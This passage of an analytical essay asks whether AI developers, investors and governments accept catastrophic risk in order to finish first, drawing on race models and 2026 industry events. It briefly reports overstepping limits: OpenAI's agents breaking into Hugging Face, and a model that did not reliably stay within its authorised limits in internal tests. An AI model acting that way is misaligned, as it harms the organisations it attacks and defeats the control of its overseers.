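Keeping one's rank does not make extinction any less bad. In the example, when everyone's consumption halves, keeping her rank saves the gambler 0.5, a third of what she would lose if only hers halved. It saves her nothing when everyone dies. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel extinction is worse, which would justify accepting less risk.

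### When defeat seems as bad as extinction

In the races described so far, the loser survives in second place, but some people think the loser might not survive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this fear in a model of teams competing to build the first AI. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

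A team that expects its rival to build AI safely gets 1 − e if it holds back and 1 if it wins, so the formula gives a threshold of e. A team with an enmity of 0.3 would accept up to a 30 per cent risk of killing everyone in order to win. If its enmity were 1, it would take any bet short of certain death. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave that case aside.

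Concern for rank alone produces little enmity if survival is worth much. In the two-laboratory example, the winner gets 11 and the loser gets 10, so enmity is 1/11, or about 0.09. If survival is worth 50 instead of 10, enmity is about 0.02. Enmity reaches 1 only if second place is worth nothing, so that a team values survival solely for the chance to be first.

High enmity more plausibly comes from fear of what the winner would do than from concern for rank. A government might believe that a hostile power with advanced AI would conquer it and kill or enslave its people. It could then accept an enormous risk without caring about being ahead, and it might be content for a friendly country to win. If it were mistaken, it would be mistaken about the rival's intentions.

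Even modest enmity can be dangerous when many teams compete or when being cautious means losing the race. In the full model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If n teams with enmity e choose without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, they settle on s = μ/(en), or on complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more.

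With two teams and μ equal to 0.5, an enmity of 0.09 leads to no risk, an enmity of 0.5 to a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and an enmity of 1 to a 75 per cent chance. But if μ is only 0.1, so that a small cut in safety can outweigh most differences in capability, an enmity of 0.09 is enough to produce a 45 per cent chance of disaster. A weak concern for rank may therefore do great harm where cutting safety decides who wins.

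### What "rational" means here

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team maximises its expected utility, and the calculations above rest on the same assumption. Calling a laboratory's bet rational in this sense means only that it fits what the laboratory wants and believes. Those preferences may still be petty, and a person who has them could wish, on reflection, that she cared less about being first.

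Her beliefs may also be wrong. If the true risk in the two-laboratory example is 10 per cent, the bet is worth 9.9 to a lone bettor, so she should refuse it. But she will accept it if she thinks the risk is 4 per cent. Competition makes this problem worse because any one laboratory can endanger everyone. When several laboratories estimate the risk separately, the most optimistic is likely to move first, and its estimate is probably too low.

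Rationality in this thin sense also gives both laboratories a reason to support an enforceable ban, because each would get 10.5 under a ban and 9.68 without one. A penalty of 0.09 for any laboratory that bets and survives would be enough to make abstaining better whatever the other did. That is less than a fifth of the gain from rising from a tie to first place. The hard part would be detecting a violation before the system was released.

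None of this shows that a laboratory is entitled to take the bet. Billions of people would face the risk without having agreed to it, and the laboratory's utility function may not account for their interests.

### Jones's model with rank added

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction society should accept for faster economic growth. In his main version, AI raises growth in consumption from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. A utilitarian planner should go ahead if that chance is below

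1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

This is again the threshold probability. As in Roussanov's model, γ sets how curved utility is. Utility is logarithmic when γ is 1 and has an upper limit when γ is above 1, however high consumption goes. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption.

His formula includes no concern for rank, but the last column of the table adds one. It assumes that the decision-maker would move permanently from the middle of the ranking to the top, and that each year at the top would be worth an extra twelfth of what a year of life is worth to her today.

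| Curvature of utility | Accepted risk in Jones's model | With first place added |
|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 38% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 11% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 9% |

With nearly logarithmic utility, the planner already accepts so much risk for consumption that concern for first place hardly matters. With more curved utility, extra consumption soon becomes worth very little, and at γ = 2 even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7 per cent. The value of first place does not depend on how much anyone consumes, so it does not shrink in this way. Concern for rank therefore has its greatest effect on people who would otherwise be cautious.

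The added column applies only to someone who expects to finish first. Jones's planner counts everyone's rank, and since average rank cannot change, the risk she accepts is still the one in the middle column. The gap between the two columns is the extra risk that a rank-seeking decision-maker would impose on everyone else. The size of that gap depends on the assumed twelfth, which nobody has measured.

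Jones's other figures are similar. In a simpler version of the model, the planner chooses how long to run an AI with a 1 per cent risk of extinction a year, and accepts a total risk of 33 per cent with logarithmic utility, 4 per cent at γ = 2 and 2 per cent at γ = 3. The paper later appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) repeats the 33 per cent but gives "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, lower than the working paper's figures for γ = 2. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same sensitivity to γ in a model where the risk of extinction builds up as consumption grows. Its planner tolerates very little risk if γ is above 1 and much more if it is 1 or less.

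Next to the 33 per cent figure, Jones asks, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" Low risk aversion would explain a willingness to gamble without any concern for rank, and so would the hope of a longer life. In Jones's model, if AI also halved the death rate, a planner with γ = 2 would accept a 29 per cent risk, because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

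In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today and assumes that AI far beyond human ability could raise their average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching it at once would then increase their life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. These figures are based on life expectancy alone, and Bostrom does not recommend them as acceptable levels of risk. He also studies whether waiting for safety research would be better.

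Concern for rank could raise such a threshold only slightly. If first place were worth another 100 years of life to the person deciding, the threshold would rise from 97.1 to 97.3 per cent. So someone who says she would accept a large risk of extinction may want first place, but she may equally expect AI to cure ageing or care unusually little about risk. To find out which, one would have to ask whether she would still take the bet if a rival she trusted was about to build the same system just as safely.

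## Do AI developers, investors and states bet this way?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Someone who wanted first place for its own sake could not sincerely make that promise. But the promise requires nothing of OpenAI until a rival qualifies, so the evidence about motives comes mostly from what developers, investors and governments say and do while they compete.

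Concern for rank explains a gamble with extinction only if the gambler values being first, can improve its chance of being first by taking more risk, knows about the danger, and accepts it for the sake of rank. There is good evidence that leading AI developers want to be first and know about the danger. It is less clear that taking more risk helps them win, and there is hardly any direct evidence that they would accept the danger for rank alone.

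### What a 25 per cent chance of disaster means

In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). He had been asked about the destruction of humanity, but his answer could include lesser disasters. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Amodei's range as 10 to 25 per cent. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction, and Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 per cent (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

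These people clearly see a danger, but their estimates cover everything that any company or government might do with AI. The estimates therefore don't show that Amodei or Musk would accept a risk of 20 or 25 per cent in order to be first. A developer's decision depends on how much its own participation changes the total risk.

Suppose the risk of extinction is q₀ if a developer abstains and q₁ if it races. Suppose also that racing would make it first instead of second. It races if

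(1 − q₁)U_win > (1 − q₀)U_lose,

where U_win and U_lose are the values of finishing first and second if humanity survives. In the earlier example with two laboratories, these values were 11 and 10. If other developers already create a risk of 24 per cent, a laboratory with those values would race as long as the total stayed below 31 per cent. A laboratory that cared only about survival would race only if it did not raise the total above 24 per cent. Both might tell an interviewer that the risk was about 25 per cent.

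Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers can make the risks "very small" if they build AI carefully, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. Someone who thinks that most of the danger comes from carelessness can believe both that the overall danger is high and that the danger from careful work is low. That person could run an AI company without being willing to risk many lives for first place. The promise to stop would be easier to test if it came with a probability.

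People's estimates of the danger also affect who stays to make the decisions. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, then resigned within months. A journalist explained on Twin Cities PBS that Coxon had concluded no company could develop AI safely because of competition and the race with China, and that he put the chance that AI ends humanity at roughly 10 per cent. If the most worried people tend to leave, those who remain will take more risk even if they care about rank no more than most people do.

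### Why developers want to lead

Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before offering its shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company admitted in it that its success depends largely on developing the most capable models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures. Anthropic therefore wants to lead and sees a danger in doing so. The reason it gives investors for wanting to lead is commercial, so this is evidence that rank is rewarded commercially.

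In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If the first company to do this pulled permanently ahead, second place could soon be worth very little.

So far, second place has been very lucrative. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's models had a difficult third quarter in 2026 and that the company struggled relative to OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in three months, to $16.8 billion. The market does not yet look winner-take-all, so a developer that risks everything to come first must either expect the market to change or want something besides revenue.

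Pride may be one motive, but it is hard to separate from others. When Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for a share sale in June, a journalist at Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that it wanted to beat OpenAI to the stock market. Such a wish could come from pride, but also from the expectation that the first company to list may attract money that would otherwise go to the second.

Taking risks may not help a developer win. Skipping safety work saves time, and weeks matter when companies are close together. But a system that nobody can control is hard to sell, and accidents take time to clear up, so skipping safety work puts a developer ahead only if the problems appear after the race is over. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September,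 after further incidents, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

### A promise to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic had said it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. This commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the commitment.

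Anthropic's stated reasons were about its rivals. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Press reports at the time also said Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is good evidence that a developer's position in the race affects the risk it will accept, but poor evidence of a concern for rank. A company that wanted to stay first could pause without losing its lead only if it was well ahead. But a company that cared only about preventing a disaster might also pause only when well ahead, because pausing would achieve little if an equally advanced rival carried on.

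The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which appeared in a journal in 2016, shows how a lead makes room for safety. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses s, the probability that its AI is safe. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is again the enmity between the teams. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what it would then expect to get. It holds back only if

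s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 can be no more than 20 per cent safe without tempting the follower to overtake. A lead of 0.4 allows 80 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. The model includes each team's preference for winning but not the reason for it. Profit, fear of the rival and a taste for rank therefore have the same effect if they produce the same enmity.

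A more recent model, built by Fernández Domingos and Han to interpret their experiment on AI races, assumes only rewards. Some players always develop safely, some never do, and two other types respond to the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Strategies that earn higher rewards spread through the population.

When more successful strategies spread quickly, the strategy that does best depends on the risk of a setback. At low risk, players who are always unsafe do best. At intermediate risk, it is those who start unsafe and then respond to their rival, and at high risk, those who start safe and then respond. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge resemble these conditional strategies, in which players are careful only when their rivals are.

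The model fits the experiment best when higher earnings have only a weak influence on which strategies spread and players often switch at random, so payoffs explain only part of what people did. As in the experiment, a setback in the model hurts only the player who suffers it, so Armstrong and colleagues' model is closer to the case of extinction.

### Slowing down together and alone

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, its chief executive called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed that every leading developer admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian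 states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk supported the call but doubted that research would slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence about whether the supporter cares about rank, because even the rank-seeking laboratories in the earlier example would benefit from a ban that applied to both. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

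A company gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rivals. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news report reposted by Freedom Bunker, adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, while Google had released four since mid-October. In the report, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

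This is the best evidence against the view that developers will take any risk to stay ahead. It also went further than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

The sacrifice may still be smaller than it looks. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay. One purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A company that wants to stay ahead would also want to stop rivals from stealing them.

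Anthropic has also chosen to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable, while Amodei wants the law to make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic is willing to fall slightly behind rivals for the sake of safety, but not far behind, as one would expect if it cared about both safety and rank. It could also reflect the belief that a long wait does little good unless rivals wait too.

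### Trusting one's own laboratory

Anthropic suggests in its prospectus that it is the company best placed to deal with the risks of AI (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). A developer that believes this has a reason to hurry even if it does not care about profit or rank.

Suppose a laboratory thinks that its system would carry a 10 per cent risk of disaster if the laboratory worked carefully and a 12 per cent risk if it hurried, while its rival's system would carry a 20 per cent risk. The laboratory has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first if it works carefully and an 80 per cent chance if it hurries. If only the first system matters, hurrying lowers the total risk from 15 per cent to 13.6 per cent, so the laboratory hurries.

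The rival may reason the same way. If the two laboratories are equally careful, both hurry and the risk rises from 10 to 12 per cent, although each was trying to lower it. Each may sincerely believe it is the safer one, but they cannot both be right. A laboratory that already wants to be first also has a motive to believe that it is safer, so it may hold the belief sincerely and still be concerned with rank.

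### When safety brings rank

A company can also try to rank first for safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Altman's promise to admit evaluators could be an example of such copying, though making the same promise is easier than doing the same work.

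If engineers, customers and journalists rank companies by safety, a desire for rank can reduce risk. States can similarly seek status by excelling in a different field. But outsiders can see a company's policies more easily than they can tell whether its models are safe, so companies may compete on whatever is visible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that recruits will praise a practice to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

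The two rankings may also reinforce each other. Amodei thinks the leading company can influence the others most, but recognises that its lead also speeds up the whole field. A wish to set the standard for safety can therefore become a reason to build the most capable models. Mowshowitz objects that a company could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent. Anthropic's strategy depends heavily on how much influence a company would lose by coming second, which neither of them measures.

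Amodei says that other companies can adopt safety methods once developers publish them. A company that only wanted to be the safest would keep its best methods secret, since sharing them helps rivals catch up. Publishing them therefore suggests that a company also wants its rivals to be safe. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can earn lasting credit for inventing a method, as scientists do under the priority rule.

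### Investors

By October 2026 investors had put $141 billion into Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for the company's stock market value. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

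Ordinary profit explains why an individual investor would agree. Suppose someone buys $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, which is one part in 150 million. Suppose also that the company raises the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and that the purchase is responsible for a proportional share of that increase. If he values his own life at $10 million, the extra risk to him costs less than a tenth of a cent, so almost any expected profit outweighs it. If all eight billion lives are valued at the same amount, the total cost is about $5 million. The shared risk hardly affects his decision because nearly all of it falls on others, and this would be true even if he didn't care about rank.

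Limited liability gives shareholders a separate reason to neglect disasters short of extinction. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in which case the victims would bear much of the loss. Limited liability doesn't benefit a shareholder if everyone dies, but he can still ignore the risk of extinction because his own purchase of shares barely changes its probability.

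Investors who fear missing the winner don't necessarily want more risk either. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but said the lead could be fleeting. An investor who can't tell which company will win can buy shares in several. If he owns equal stakes in them, he has no financial reason to care which comes first, and a costly race between them may reduce his returns.

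Professional fund managers have another reason to buy AI stocks. The New Republic reports that these stocks accounted for nearly three-quarters of the 2026 gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A manager who had avoided them would probably have fallen well behind, which usually means a smaller bonus and less new money from investors. She can remove that danger by holding AI stocks in the same proportion as the index. She would then be buying them to avoid standing out rather than to gamble for first place.

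Shareholders may also have little say over the pace of development. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. An independent trust can choose a majority of the board, and the directors must weigh investors' interests against the public benefit. The founders' wish to lead may therefore matter more than their shareholders' impatience, though Anthropic will still depend on investors if it needs more money.

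### The United States and China

Governments want to lead too, but it is unclear whether they want rank for its own sake. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". This suggests that he expects the leader to gain something, presumably wealth and power. He may also enjoy being first, but the remark is not enough to tell whether he does.

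Alberto reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to restrain China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The complaint about exclusion resembles those of states that feel they get less recognition than they deserve. But a government would object to being held back even if it wanted AI only for security and economic growth.

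Security is the most explicit motive in the American debate. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wants any slowdown to be accompanied by restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. So if the United States alone slowed down by a year, it could lose its lead unless China slowed down too or the restrictions widened the gap.

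Neither the United States nor China has publicly named a probability of extinction that it would accept in order to lead in AI. Their conduct suggests some concern about shared risks. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two states can use such a channel to reduce the chance of a common disaster while still competing to lead, and talks between only two countries may also confirm their status as the leading AI powers.

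### How to separate the motives

The motives lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary race but not in less ordinary ones. The table shows how an actor with only one of these motives should respond to two changes, assuming that racing carries some danger.

| Motive | A trusted, equally careful rival is about to win | All competitors must share the profits equally |
|---|---|---|
| Taste for rank | Keeps racing | Keeps racing |
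| Profit | Keeps racing | Slows down |
| Fear of a hostile rival | Slows down | Keeps racing if the rival is hostile |
| Belief that its own system is safer | Slows down | Keeps racing if rivals are less careful |

Real actors have several motives at once, so the size of their response would matter more than its direction. Researchers could ask employees of AI companies how much extra risk they would accept to finish ahead of a rival, and randomly vary how trustworthy the rival is and whether it would share its profits. This survey would vary one motive at a time, although it would collect answers to hypothetical questions rather than observe decisions.

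Comparing a government's reactions to different rivals would help show whether it cares about rank itself. A state that feared what China might do with advanced AI should be fairly relaxed if Britain or Japan took the lead, whereas a state that wanted to be first would mind that almost as much as a Chinese lead.

Internal records could be more revealing than public statements, especially records of decisions where rank and profit favored different choices. For example, a company might have spent heavily to top a public ranking of models that its customers ignored. The most direct evidence would be a document showing that a developer estimated how much its project added to the risk of extinction, accepted that a trusted rival could do the same work as safely, and went ahead to avoid coming second.
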